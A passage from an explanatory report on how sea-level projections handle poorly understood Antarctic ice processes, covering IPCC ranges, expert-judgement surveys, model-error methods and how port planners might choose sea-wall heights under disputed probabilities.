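| Starting conditions | Antarctica | about 18 cm |
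| Melting in partly floating grid cells | Antarctica | about 24 cm |
| Cliff collapse | Antarctica | 95th percentile rises from under 43 cm to well over 1 m |

A missing process that affects only Thwaites is very unlikely to add a metre to sea level by 2100. Christine Dow, a glaciologist who studied the tidal movements with Rignot, estimates that the whole glacier holds enough ice to raise sea level by 60 cm. To add a metre, a missing process would have to speed up ice loss across several large basins. The break-up of ice shelves followed by cliff collapse could do this, if cliffs fail as easily as some models assume. A large inflow of warm water under the Weddell Sea's ice shelves might also affect a wide area, but Youngs and colleagues have not yet estimated its effect on sea level.

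The same omissions can matter much more after 2100. In the ensemble of Coulon and colleagues, Antarctica adds 0.73 to 5.95 m to sea level by 2300 under very high emissions, and the medians of the two models are close, at 2.67 and 2.73 m. Under low emissions the range is −0.09 to 1.74 m, but the medians are far apart, at 1.10 and 0.03 m.

Under very high emissions, the warming is eventually enough to make West Antarctica collapse in every run, despite the differences between the two models, though in some runs this happens only after 2300. A missing process would therefore mainly change how soon the collapse happens. Under low emissions, it could determine whether West Antarctica retreats much at all.

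Both models leave out cliff collapse and hydrofracture, so their close agreement under very high emissions does not make 2.7 m a safe central estimate. DeConto and colleagues' model, which includes these processes, gives 6.87 to 13.55 m by 2300. Coulon and colleagues also left out the rapid bedrock uplift that could delay retreat in West Antarctica.

### Why the effects do not add up

The separately published effects can't simply be added to a standard projection, because several of them involve the same ice. If seawater under the ice gave Thwaites a 60% chance of leaving its ridge, and another process independently gave it a 40% chance, the combined chance would be 76% rather than 100%, because the glacier can leave the ridge only once.

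The effects are also measured against different baselines. The grounding-zone result is the difference between a new model of Thwaites and earlier ones, while Gao and colleagues compare two versions of a model of the whole continent. Their version with measured melt rates already has a weaker ice shelf at Thwaites and a grounding line further inland, so adding 15 mm for the grounding zone could count some of the same loss twice.

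One process can also weaken another. If meltwater shields the Amundsen Sea coast, the water that tides push under Thwaites will be colder and melt less ice. Van den Akker and colleagues found a similar overlap when they started their model with today's observed ice loss instead of a steady ice sheet. This made less difference as the ocean warmed more, because the new melting outweighed the losses already under way.

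Adding up the separate effects of processes can also greatly underestimate their combined effect. In Sun and Gudmundsson's 100-year simulations of the Amundsen Sea glaciers, continuously removing the ice shelves added about 5 cm to sea-level rise, and applying the 2016 cliff rule with the shelves in place added about 37 cm. Doing both added about 127 cm, three times the sum of the separate effects, because cliffs kept forming where the shelves could not grow back.

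## How does the IPCC now report processes it cannot quantify?

Governments expect every IPCC assessment to give a sea-level range, even though nobody can yet say how all these effects combine. In 2007 the IPCC published a range that excluded rapid changes in ice flow. It included some of them in 2013, and in 2021 it published two sets of projections, only one of which included the least understood ice processes.

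### Rapid ice flow enters the range in 2013

*Sea Level Change* (Church, Clark and colleagues, 2013), the sea-level chapter of the next assessment, projected a likely rise of 0.52 to 0.98 m by 2100 under very high emissions. The sea-level figures were higher than in 2007, although projected warming had hardly changed. *IPCC's New Estimates for Increased Sea Level Rise* (Yale Climate Connections, 2013) attributes the increase partly to faster ice flow and partly to better modelling of thermal expansion and melting.

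Models still could not simulate the changes in flow reliably. The IPCC therefore set a lowest and a highest contribution for each ice sheet and treated every value in between as equally likely. It used the same limits for all emissions scenarios, except for Greenland under the highest one, where it assumed faster ice flow. According to the caption of the IPCC's *Figure TS.21*, the limits were shared because too little was known to calculate the effect of emissions, not because emissions would have no effect.

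With this shortcut, Antarctica's median contribution to sea-level rise was 0.06 m under low emissions but only 0.04 m under very high emissions, because warmer air brought more snow to the continent while the allowance for ice flow stayed the same.

The IPCC also began calling the 5th to 95th percentile range of its model results "likely". In 2007 it had given that range no probability. It judged that climate models might not cover all the uncertainty about future warming, so it gave their 90% range for temperature a probability lower than 90%. Those temperatures drove the sea-level projections, so the IPCC gave the sea-level range the same label.

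For a bell curve, this amounts to assuming that the real uncertainty is about 1.7 times as wide as the spread of the models. This partly allows for whatever the models leave out, but it extends both ends of the range equally, whereas rapid ice loss would mainly raise the upper end.

The IPCC addressed a collapse of Antarctica's marine ice in a separate statement. It wrote that only such a collapse could raise sea level substantially above the likely range this century. It could not give a precise figure, but had medium confidence that the extra rise would not exceed "several tenths of a metre". A port authority that took "several" to mean three to five would have planned for a total rise of about 1.3 to 1.5 m.

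Two years later, Clark et al. (2015) still thought that nobody could reliably estimate a rise outside the likely range. In a 2019 special report, the IPCC used five newer modelling studies to revise its Antarctic estimate. Antarctica's median contribution under very high emissions rose from 0.04 to 0.12 m, and the likely range for total sea-level rise became 0.61 to 1.10 m.

### Two sets of projections in 2021

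*Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* finds good agreement between the median projections in the 2013, 2019 and 2021 reports. Measured from the same starting period, the medians for 2100 under the highest emissions are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.77 m. In 2021, the IPCC made a larger change to how it presented the upper end of its projections.

Fox-Kemper and colleagues sorted ice processes by how well scientists can project them. The main projections include only processes in which they had at least medium confidence. A second set adds low-confidence processes, using a formal survey of experts' judgements and the 2021 cliff-collapse model by DeConto and colleagues. The table gives the total sea-level rise since 1995–2014 in metres. For 2100, the 17th–83rd percentile range follows each median in brackets. For 2300, only the ranges are available.

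| Year and treatment of ice | Low emissions (m) | High emissions (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2100, medium-confidence processes only | 0.44 (0.32–0.62) | 0.77 (0.63–1.01) |
| 2100, with low-confidence processes | 0.45 (0.32–0.79) | 0.88 (0.63–1.60) |
| 2300, standard assessment of the ice sheets | 0.6–1.5 | 2.2–5.9 |
| 2300, expert judgement | 1.0–3.1 | 2.4–6.3 |
| 2300, cliff-collapse model | 1.4–2.1 | 9.5–16.2 |

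Under high emissions, adding the low-confidence processes raises the upper end of the projected range for 2100 by 0.59 m and the median by 0.11 m, but leaves the lower end unchanged. The invented example earlier showed the same pattern.

The 1.60 m comes from the experts, whose judgements give a total of 0.70 to 1.60 m, while the cliff-collapse model gives 0.82 to 1.19 m. The experts' upper figure is higher partly because they allowed for as much as 0.59 m from Greenland, compared with 0.18 m in the main projections. By 2150 the cliff-collapse model has the higher upper figure, at 4.82 m compared with the experts' 2.94 m.

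The division into two sets no longer applies for 2300, because Fox-Kemper and colleagues have low confidence in all the totals. Combining these methods with other published studies, they give a sea-level rise of 0.3 to 3.1 m under low emissions. Under high emissions they give 1.7 to 6.8 m without cliff collapse, and up to 16 m with it.

The IPCC also declined to give a "very likely" range, which would need at least a 90% probability of containing the outcome. The low-confidence processes could add too much to the total for anyone to defend such a range.

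### Low confidence does not mean unlikely

The IPCC uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Confidence reflects the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree, while likelihood is a probability. Siegert, Alley and colleagues (2020) explain the difference in *Twenty-first century sea-level rise could exceed IPCC projections for strong-warming futures* and report that users often take such terms in their everyday sense.

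"Low confidence" in a rise of 1.60 m means that the evidence behind the number is weak, so the real chance of such a rise could be higher or lower than the projections imply. Similarly, if only three people had ever had an illness and two of them recovered quickly, a doctor might put a new patient's chance of a quick recovery at two in three but have low confidence in that figure, because one more case could change it a lot.

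The main range uses both scales, since "likely" here covers only processes projected with at least medium confidence. The chance of passing 1.01 m under high emissions could therefore be well above the 17% implied by the percentiles.

### Combining methods in a probability box

The IPCC merges the different methods with a probability box, or p-box, which bounds several probability distributions so that the IPCC doesn't have to decide which is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method projects a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 m and a standard deviation of 0.15 m, and a second gives a mean of 0.90 m and a standard deviation of 0.30 m.

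| | First method | Second method | Probability box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th percentile | 0.46 m | 0.61 m | 0.46 m |
| 83rd percentile | 0.74 m | 1.19 m | 1.19 m |
| Chance of more than 1 m | 0.4% | 37% | 0.4% to 37% |

The box takes the lower of the two 17th percentiles and the higher of the two 83rd percentiles. The rise has an 83% chance of falling between 0.46 and 1.19 m if the first method is right and a 76% chance if the second is right, so the range is "likely" in either case. Averaging the methods equally would give a single 19% chance of passing 1 m, but this assumes that both are equally trustworthy.

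Fox-Kemper and colleagues built the main Antarctic range this way from two multi-model projects, and used the average of the two medians as the central estimate. For the low-confidence range, they widened the box to include the experts' judgements and the cliff-collapse model.

A box has two weaknesses. The true distribution can lie outside it if every method in it omits the same process, and adding a method can widen the box but never narrow it. New simulations in which cliffs stay standing, such as those of Morlighem and colleagues, could not lower an upper end that came from the cliff-collapse model unless the IPCC first removed or revised that model.

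### A storyline without a probability

Fox-Kemper and colleagues also provide a storyline, an account of how a very large rise might come about. In this storyline, strong warming comes first. Meltwater and warmer currents then break up Antarctica's ice shelves sooner than models project. Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers lose their floating ice, and both marine instabilities begin around the continent. Greenland also melts faster, because stalled summer weather brings more extreme melting and meltwater and algae darken the ice.

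One or two Antarctic processes at the top of their plausible ranges would be enough to produce this outcome, as would several at moderate levels. All of them depend on warming, so they would tend to occur together, and treating them as independent would understate the probability of the combined outcome.

The storyline focuses on when the sea will pass a given height rather than whether it will. Fox-Kemper and colleagues have high confidence that it will eventually rise more than 1.01 m in any scenario with further warming, though this could take centuries or millennia. Under high emissions, the main projections show a rise of 1 m by about 2100 to 2150. With the low-confidence processes included, the sea could rise 1 m by about 2080 and 2 m by about 2110. Fox-Kemper and colleagues suggest watching Thwaites Glacier for early warning, because at its present rate of retreat it would reach a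 deeper bed in about 30 years.

The IPCC calls this a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, an awkward name. Fox-Kemper and colleagues write that nobody can currently put a robust number on the likelihood, so "low" is a judgement.

The IPCC's later synthesis report includes a graph that shows the storyline as a dashed line outside the likely range. The line marks the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence projections, which is 1.60 m in 2100. It is not a worst case, since the 95th percentile of the same projections is 2.3 m.

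### Readers who stop at the main range

That mistake appeared in *Science* within weeks of the 2013 report. A news article by R. A. Kerr gave the IPCC's figures as 40 to 60 cm by late in the century, with "a worst case of 1 meter by 2100". *Sea Level Rise by 2100*, a letter in reply from the scientists who wrote the chapter, stated that their figures for the highest emissions were likely ranges. Kerr had read the top of a likely range as a limit, and planners could make the same mistake.

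Siegert and colleagues say that, in their "considerable but anecdotal" experience, some coastal planners and policymakers treat the top of the likely range as the worst case or as the upper limit for practical designs. They were writing about the 2019 range of 0.61 to 1.10 m, and they argue that sea level is far more likely to rise by more than this range than by less. Projections from models that omit rapid ice loss inevitably have an upper end that is too low, while nothing comparable could make the rise much smaller than projected.

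They support this with two surveys of experts about the 2013 projections. The top of the likely range should have had about a 17% chance of being too low, but the experts put the chance much higher, at 42% in one survey and 45% in the other. Both figures are opinions, and the 45% counts only the experts who replied.

Siegert and colleagues go too far in asking the IPCC to stress that ice-sheet and ocean dynamics can lead to "higher, but not lower" outcomes, because some missing processes, such as rapid bedrock uplift, usually slow ice loss. Siegert and colleagues also suggest the text of the 2007 report as a guide, although reporters misread that report too.

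The 2021 report met much of their criticism. It names the missing processes, gives numbers for them and cites Siegert and colleagues in its discussion of the storyline. But the main range is still easier to copy. The IPCC's graph of future sea level shows the low-confidence ranges only as light shading, and only for one low and one high scenario. The data files are also split into separate folders for medium and low confidence, as Garner and Kopp describe in their guide to the *IPCC AR6 sea-level change projection files*, so someone who opens only the medium-confidence folder will not see the 1.60 m figure.

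The low-confidence folder also has no projections for SSP3-7.0, a scenario between the moderate and the highest emissions. Millman and colleagues describe SSP3-7.0 as today's path in a paper published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* on 23 April 2026, and advise planning for more than 1 m of sea-level rise by 2100 if it continues. They also examine how realistic the IPCC's two lowest scenarios are and conclude that low-end projections may understate both the speed and the size of the rise.

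The paper argues both that people will probably emit more than the low scenarios assume and that models leave out some of the ways ice can be lost. Higher emissions alone do not lead to 1 m of sea-level rise, because the IPCC's likely range for SSP3-7.0 is 0.55 to 0.90 m. The advice therefore depends on the missing processes, or on a planner wanting more safety than a likely range provides. *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100*, a summary by Klein and Pearson (2026), is more alarming than the paper's abstract, stating that higher-end sea levels "should be expected" on a higher-emissions path.

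### Too much trust in a weak number

Publishing low-confidence numbers carries the opposite risk, that readers will trust them too much. In a table, 1.60 m looks as reliable as 1.01 m. Clark and colleagues had low confidence in projections that rely on experts' estimates. Fox-Kemper and colleagues note that nobody has examined the experts' reasoning in detail, and that some experts may have counted processes that no one can yet quantify.

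Since 2021, finer simulations have also cast doubt on the cliff-collapse model's rule for cliffs, but the IPCC's tables still include the figures of 4.82 m for 2150 and 16 m for 2300. A planner who designs for these figures might spend a lot protecting against a rise that may not happen.

This is a reason to label the numbers clearly, but a weak reason to leave them out. In 2007 the IPCC gave no estimate for rapid ice loss, and readers took 0.59 m as the upper limit. A reader who sees 1.60 m marked as uncertain at least knows that the rise could exceed 1.01 m.

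### Sea-level tools that make different choices

Many projections now come from emulators that estimate total sea-level rise, not just ice loss. *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1* (Nauels, Möller and colleagues, September 2026) compared seven of them. All seven used the same 600 simulations of future temperature and ocean heat, so differences in their results came from the sea-level models. The table shows how each emulator handles rapid Antarctic ice loss.

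| Emulator | Rapid Antarctic ice loss |
|---|---|
| FACTS (seven versions) | Two use the cliff-collapse model, one uses expert judgement, four use neither |
| BRICK | Begins above an uncertain temperature threshold |
| FRISIA | Similar to BRICK, but users can switch it on or off |
| SURFER | Tipping point at 6.8 °C of warming |
| MAGICC | Fitted to an earlier model's runs without cliff collapse |
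| ProFSea | Fitted to ice-sheet models, leaving out experiments with ice-shelf collapse |
| MP25 | Fitted to past changes and the IPCC's medium-confidence projections |

Under high emissions, the median Antarctic contribution by 2100 ranges from almost nothing to more than 0.5 m, depending on the emulator. By 2300, median total sea-level rise ranges from about 2 m to about 10 m. Running the emulators with their own climate models instead made little difference. Most emulators also come close to the observed rate of rise for 2006–2025, so the recent record cannot show which treatment of Antarctica is right.

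Two cities could plan for the same emissions and get very different upper limits for sea-level rise because their consultants used different software. A development version of FACTS produced the IPCC's 2021 projections, but even FACTS users have to choose among seven versions.

Nauels and colleagues combine all the results in a single probability box, without separating medium from low confidence. For 2100, the range is 0.20 to 0.89 m under low emissions and 0.45 to 1.55 m under high emissions. A single range is harder to quote selectively, but readers can no longer see how much of it depends on weak evidence. The central estimate is an average of the medians, so it depends on which emulators took part, and FACTS supplied seven of the 13 sets of results.

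The upper ends of the FACTS ranges are close to the IPCC's: 1.55 m against 1.60 m for 2100, and 15.8 m against 16.2 m for 2300. FACTS draws on the same expert judgements and cliff-collapse model as the IPCC did, so this agreement is hardly independent confirmation. The newest version also interpolates between the scenarios that the experts and modellers considered, to give figures for emissions paths they did not. For SSP3-7.0, which is missing from the IPCC's data, the combined box runs from 0.39 to 1.42 m by 2100, but the upper part of that range rests on the same low-confidence sources.

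Nauels and colleagues plan to repeat the comparison with the scenarios for the next generation of climate models. Millman and colleagues want the IPCC to keep reporting the risk of extreme sea-level rise in its seventh assessment, and Klein and Pearson specifically want it in the summary for policymakers. If the IPCC uses a probability box again, it will also have to decide whether to keep the 2021 cliff-collapse results.

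## Can an omitted process be given a probability?

The IPCC gave no 90% range for sea-level rise in 2021, but a port authority that wants to know the chance of a 1.5 m rise still needs a probability for the least understood ice processes. Researchers can ask experts for one, estimate a model's error from its past mismatches, or assign probabilities to rival models, though none of these methods relies on data alone.

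### Scoring the experts

In structured expert judgement, researchers collect experts' probability estimates by a fixed procedure and combine them. Ice-sheet researchers have used the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, which first tests the experts with calibration questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For example, *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) asked how much mass Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in 2009/10. Experts answer each question with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

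Cooke's method scores each expert's accuracy by how well the true answers fit the expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. With 16 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the 5th percentile, one above the 95th, and the rest split evenly above and below the median. That result scores about 0.99 out of 1. An overconfident expert with four true answers below the 5th percentile and four above the 95th scores about 0.001.

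The method also scores how narrow the ranges are, since a very wide range is accurate but useless. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts below a minimum accuracy get no weight. In practice, accuracy affects the weights far more. In the larger of the two ice-sheet surveys, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), accuracy scores varied over seven orders of magnitude, while narrowness scores varied only by a factor of three.

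### Two surveys of ice-sheet experts

The table compares the two surveys. The contributions are from Greenland and Antarctica together.

| | Bamber and Aspinall | Bamber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 13 (of 26 invited) | 22 |
| Calibration questions | 4 | 16 |
| Main question | How fast will each ice sheet be raising sea level in 2100? | How will snowfall, meltwater runoff and discharge change on each ice sheet by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300? |
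| Warming by 2100 | Experts' own forecast, about 3.5 °C | 2 °C or 5 °C |
| Median contribution by 2100 | 29 cm | 26 cm or 51 cm |
| 95th percentile | 84 cm | 81 cm or 178 cm |

After adding thermal expansion, glaciers and land water, Bamber and colleagues got a median total rise of 1.11 m by 2100 with 5 °C of warming, and a 95th percentile of 2.38 m. For the port, interpolating between their percentiles gives a roughly 28% chance that the sea will rise more than 1.5 m with that much warming.

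They also asked how extreme outcomes were linked, such as how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed an expert's 95th percentile if its discharge did the same. The probability would be 5% if the two were independent, but the same strong warming could cause both. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

The experts disagreed about basic matters, such as why West Antarctica's ice loss had recently sped up. Seven thought the cause was largely natural variability, seven put more weight on outside causes such as warming, and eight weighted the two equally. For Greenland, 18 of the 22 blamed outside causes.

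The final numbers also come from only eight of the 22 experts, those who passed the accuracy test. The cutoff with the best score would have left two, but Bamber and colleagues chose a looser one so that both of their workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain, were well represented. One of the eight, whose answers were weighted heavily, had counted all the ice that crosses the grounding line, including ice that already displaces seawater. The team had to correct those answers with an ice-sheet model.

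### The same answers, pooled differently

The upper tail depends heavily on how researchers process the experts' answers. Bamber and Aspinall asked about the rate of rise in 2100, then calculated the total by assuming that the rate would increase linearly. They also had to fit a full probability curve to only three percentiles for each ice sheet.

De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reworked the same answers. When they made the curves pass exactly through the three percentiles, the 95th percentile for 2100 rose from 84 to 117 cm. When they instead set the lowest possible rate at −3 mm a year for every ice sheet, the 95th percentile fell to 70 cm. The experts had not been asked about the lowest possible rate, but it largely determined the top of the curve.

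They preferred a third result, 53 cm, which came from weighting all the experts equally. They thought a few experts who happened to have high weights had raised the original figure with their very high estimates for Antarctica.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that this method amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles. Suppose one expert is almost sure of a 20 cm rise and another is almost sure of 200 cm. Averaging their percentiles gives a confident forecast of 110 cm, which both would reject, while averaging their probabilities gives an even chance of each expert's forecast. Averaged percentiles failed a standard accuracy test in 18 of 33 expert surveys with calibration questions.

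This is a good argument against the 53 cm estimate, but it does not settle the choice between 70 and 117 cm. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke accept that there are other ways to fit the curves.

### Experts who have read the same papers

The workshops for the larger survey took place in early 2018, less than two years after DeConto and Pollard published their first projections that included cliff collapse. DeConto was one of the experts surveyed. Bamber and colleagues think the survey's rather high results probably reflect those projections and other recent studies. DeConto's team has since lowered its figures for 2100, but the survey still reflects what the experts believed in 2018.

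The judgments of 22 experts who have read the same influential paper are not independent. Bamber and colleagues found that leaving out any one expert hardly changed the scores of the pooled forecast, and that the American and European groups broadly agreed. Neither check would reveal an error that both groups had picked up from the same source.

Older surveys may not account for cliff collapse. Bakker, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Sea-level projections representing deeply uncertain ice-sheet contributions*, point out that it is unclear whether earlier experts had considered hydrofracture and cliff failure acting together. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the experts in a survey had already considered cliff collapse before adding it to their results. Adding it to the 2018 results would count some of the same evidence twice.

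Double counting can also make a forecast look better supported than it is. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* fitted an Antarctic model to experts' estimates and got a 90% range of 0.14 to 0.55 m by 2100. Adding evidence from ancient climates and modern instruments narrowed the range only slightly, to 0.15 to 0.55 m. The experts may have judged well, but they may also have based their estimates on much the same evidence.

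The hardest problem is that experts' calibration can only be tested on questions with known answers. According to Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, tests across 62 surveys showed that performance weights generally beat equal weights, but those tests used questions with checkable answers. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that the conditions for sound expert judgement are difficult to meet for unobserved events. An expert who judges the uncertainty in last year's glacier data well could still be badly wrong about a 120 km wide ice cliff.

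### Estimating the model's error from past data

A forecaster can also add a term for the model's error and estimate it from observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, developed the standard method in 2001 and tried it on data from a nuclear accident at Tomsk in Russia. In its simplest form, it is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is an observation, such as the ice lost in one year, and x stands for the conditions at the time, such as the ocean temperature. The model's output is η(x, θ), where θ stands for its adjustable settings. The discrepancy δ(x) is the gap between the real world and the model's output with the right settings, and ε is measurement error.

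Before seeing any data, the modeller usually assumes that δ is a smooth curve that is as likely to be above zero as below it. The modeller then uses the data to shift the curve towards the observed differences between the model and reality.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) showed how this can fail with an example that O'Hagan (2015) summarises in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*. At low effort, a machine produces 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction takes a growing share as effort increases. The model leaves out friction and assumes that work equals a constant efficiency times effort.

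Without a discrepancy term, 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 give an efficiency of 0.562, with a standard error of 0.029. With 91 measurements, the estimate is 0.571 and the standard error falls to 0.012. Unlimited data would give exactly 0.565, so the modeller would become certain of a wrong value. The fitted line's error also grows beyond the measured range. At an effort of 6 the line predicts 3.4 units of work when the true value is 3.0, and at 20 it predicts 11.3 when the true value is 6.5.

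Adding δ makes the estimated efficiency properly uncertain, though its range still misses 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more measurements. More measurements from that range don't improve predictions at an effort of 6. The data constrain only the sum of the model and the discrepancy, so for any efficiency, some curve δ will make up the difference.

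Knowing something about friction helps, because the modeller can then specify that the loss is zero at zero effort and increases with effort. O'Hagan concludes that better prior knowledge of the discrepancy improves the chance of finding the true settings, but that predicting beyond the data also requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves there, which he calls "seriously challenging".

The satellite record of ice sheets covers about three decades, during which most of Antarctica's large ice shelves stayed in place. Suppose a model has underestimated ice loss by the equivalent of 0.1 mm of sea level a year. If that gap stays the same for 75 years, correcting for it adds less than 1 cm to the projection for 2100. But if ice cliffs start to collapse once the shelves have gone, the gap could become a hundred times as large, with no earlier sign of this in the satellite record.

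The standard method wouldn't carry the 0.1 mm forward indefinitely. Far from the data, the expected discrepancy gradually returns to zero, so the central forecast again matches the model's. The range around it widens equally in both directions. To make the range extend further upward, the modeller has to specify what happens after the ice shelves are lost, which takes the same kind of judgement that experts use in the surveys.

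Warm periods in the distant past provide some data from beyond the threshold. Ruckert and colleagues fitted a simple model without cliff collapse, and it underestimated Antarctic ice loss in the last interglacial by about 1 m. That shortfall is in the total after thousands of years, but a forecast for 2100 requires the rate of loss.

### Weighting rival models

A mixture gives each rival model a probability and averages their forecasts. With two models, the chance that the sea will rise more than y is

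(1 − w) × P₁(y) + w × P₂(y)

where P₁(y) is the chance according to the model without the disputed process, P₂(y) is the chance according to the model with it, and w is the probability that the second model is right.

Kopp and colleagues published percentiles for their 2014 projection and for the version that used DeConto and Pollard's 2016 Antarctic runs. Interpolating between these percentiles gives a 1.6% chance of more than 1.5 m of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions in the first projection, and 48% in the second. The table shows how this chance changes as the 2016 runs are given more weight.

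| Weight on the 2016 runs | Median (cm) | 95th percentile (cm) | Chance of more than 1.5 m | Chance of more than 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79 | 123 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 79 | 127 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 80 | 141 | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 82 | 160 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 86 | 194 | 11% | 4.4% |

Raising the probability of collapse from 1% to 20% raises the median by only 7 cm but the 95th percentile by 67 cm. Two forecasters could therefore agree closely about the most likely outcome and still differ fivefold on the chance of a 1.5 m rise. As with the expert surveys, the result depends on averaging probabilities rather than percentiles. At a 10% probability of collapse, the mixture's 95th percentile is 160 cm, while a weighted average of the two separate 95th percentiles would be 135 cm.

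The figures only illustrate the method. Some of the 2016 runs have no cliff collapse, and later work suggests that the runs lose too much ice by 2100. The 2014 projection also drew on Bamber and Aspinall's survey, so it may already partly account for rapid ice loss.

A mixture's weakness is that the evidence barely constrains w, so the final weight on cliff collapse stays close to whatever the forecaster started with. In Edwards and colleagues' tests of the 2016 model, 55% of the versions with cliff collapse passed, compared with 51% of those without it. If a forecaster starts with a 10% weight on cliff collapse and uses these pass rates as the strength of the evidence, the weight rises to just under 11%.

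A forecaster can also give some weight to the possibility that both models omit an important process. No model can supply a distribution for that case, but the forecaster can still work out limits. For example, the forecaster could start from the mixture with a 10% weight and give 5% of the total to the unknown process. The chance of the rise passing 1.5 m would then be about 6% if that process never pushed it above that level, and about 11% if it always did. These limits act like a small probability box around the mixture.

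Bakker and colleagues published their projection for very high emissions alongside three cases, in which a collapse in West Antarctica adds nothing, 79 cm or 3.3 m by 2100. They stressed that they were not assigning probabilities to the cases. This avoids inventing probabilities, but anyone who has to give the chance of a 1.5 m rise will need to supply them.

### A procedure for forecasters

The same steps apply to any forecast that starts from a model's range. The example here is the IPCC's main 2021 range for high emissions, 0.63 to 1.01 m of sea-level rise by 2100.

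1. List what the model leaves out or holds fixed. For this range the list includes the break-up of ice shelves by meltwater, cliff collapse, seawater under grounded ice, rapid bedrock uplift, and icebergs jammed in front of glaciers.

2. Judge the sign and size of each omission by the forecast date. Seawater under Thwaites might add 1 or 2 cm. Bedrock uplift usually slows the loss, but mostly after 2100. Only shelf break-up followed by cliff collapse seems able to add half a metre or more.

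3. Check how earlier additions changed the estimate. The IPCC's range went up when it included rapid ice flow in 2013. The 2016 runs with cliff collapse nearly doubled the median total, but DeConto's team later cut its Antarctic figure to between a third and a half of the original. A striking first result from one model therefore deserves a discount, though one case can't show how large the discount should be.

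4. Widen the range on the side where the reasons point. Suppose the forecaster settles on a 10% chance that cliff collapse adds between 0.2 and 1.0 m, with every value in between equally likely. The processes that slow ice loss look small by 2100, so the lower end can stay roughly where it is.

5. Publish the model's forecast and the adjusted one together, with the assumptions that separate them.

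The table shows the result, assuming that each half of the IPCC's range follows a bell curve.

| | If the missing processes add nothing | With a 10% chance of cliff collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.77 m | 0.80 m |
| 17th–83rd percentile | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.64–1.10 m |
| 95th percentile | 1.18 m | 1.44 m |
| Chance of more than 1.5 m | 0.2% | 4% |

The left column gives a conditional forecast, which holds only if the omissions don't matter. The forecast in the right column doesn't need that assumption, but it still depends on high emissions. The right column's range is much narrower than the IPCC's low-confidence range of 0.63 to 1.60 m, which comes from a probability box and so doesn't weight the methods.

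### Is the adjustment just opinion?

One objection is that the 10% is an opinion that looks like a result, whereas model output at least comes from equations that other people can check. A forecaster who wants an alarming number can choose 20% and report an 8% chance of passing 1.5 m, while one who wants a reassuring number can choose 1%. Readers may also copy the adjusted figure without its assumptions, just as they copied 0.59 m from the IPCC's 2007 table without the label above it.

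A forecaster who uses the model's range unchanged implicitly gives the omitted process a probability of zero. For cliff collapse, zero is a stronger claim than 1% or 10%, and the evidence doesn't support it, because versions of the model with and without the process fit the past about equally well.

The objection is a good reason to make the opinion easy to find and replace. Forecasters can write down the weight and their reasons before they calculate its effect, which makes it harder to choose a weight that gives the result they want. If they also publish the chance of passing 1.5 m when cliffs collapse, which is 39% in this example, readers can substitute their own weight. Someone who thinks 2% is more realistic than 10% would get about a 1% chance of passing 1.5 m.

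## How can planners act when experts disagree about the probability?

A port authority has to choose a height for its sea wall, and the best height depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose each metre by which the wall turns out too low costs Cu, and each metre by which it turns out too high costs Co. The expected cost is lowest if the port builds for the level that the sea has a probability of

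Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

of staying below. One more centimetre of wall is wasted if the sea stays lower and prevents damage if the sea rises higher. If a shortfall costs 19 times as much as an excess, the two effects balance when the sea has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the wall, because 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. The port should then build for the 95th percentile.

The median doesn't affect this choice. In the invented example earlier, the omitted process raised the median by only 2 cm but the 95th percentile from 0.85 to 1.10 m, so the wall should be 25 cm higher. If the port built to only 0.85 m, its expected cost would rise by as much as 19 cm of unneeded wall would cost. It would waste about the same amount by building to 1.10 m if the process can't happen.

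Real costs are rarely this simple. A few centimetres of water over a wall may only wet a road, while a little more may flood a metro station. Once a whole district is under water, extra depth adds less damage. The formula also compares average costs, so it treats a small chance of losing a hospital like any other expense, and it assumes the port can build only once.

Its most serious weakness is that it needs one agreed probability distribution. Kopp and colleagues published two projections for very high emissions, one based largely on expert judgement and one that used the 2016 runs with cliff collapse. At 19 to 1, the port should build for 1.23 m under the first projection and 2.43 m under the second.

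### Choosing without one distribution

Bakker and colleagues call uncertainty "deep" when experts can't agree on a probability range or are unwilling to give one. They used a simple model with 39 adjustable settings and put probabilities only on the parts of sea-level rise where they thought this was reasonable. The model's 90% range for 2100 is 0.40 to 0.71 m under low emissions and 0.85 to 1.59 m under very high emissions.

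Their three separate cases for a collapse of West Antarctica add 0, 0.79 and 3.3 m to the range for very high emissions, giving totals of 0.85–1.59 m, 1.64–2.38 m and 4.15–4.89 m. The last case would require the whole West Antarctic Ice Sheet to disintegrate within a couple of decades, far faster than in the later simulations of Thwaites and its neighbours.

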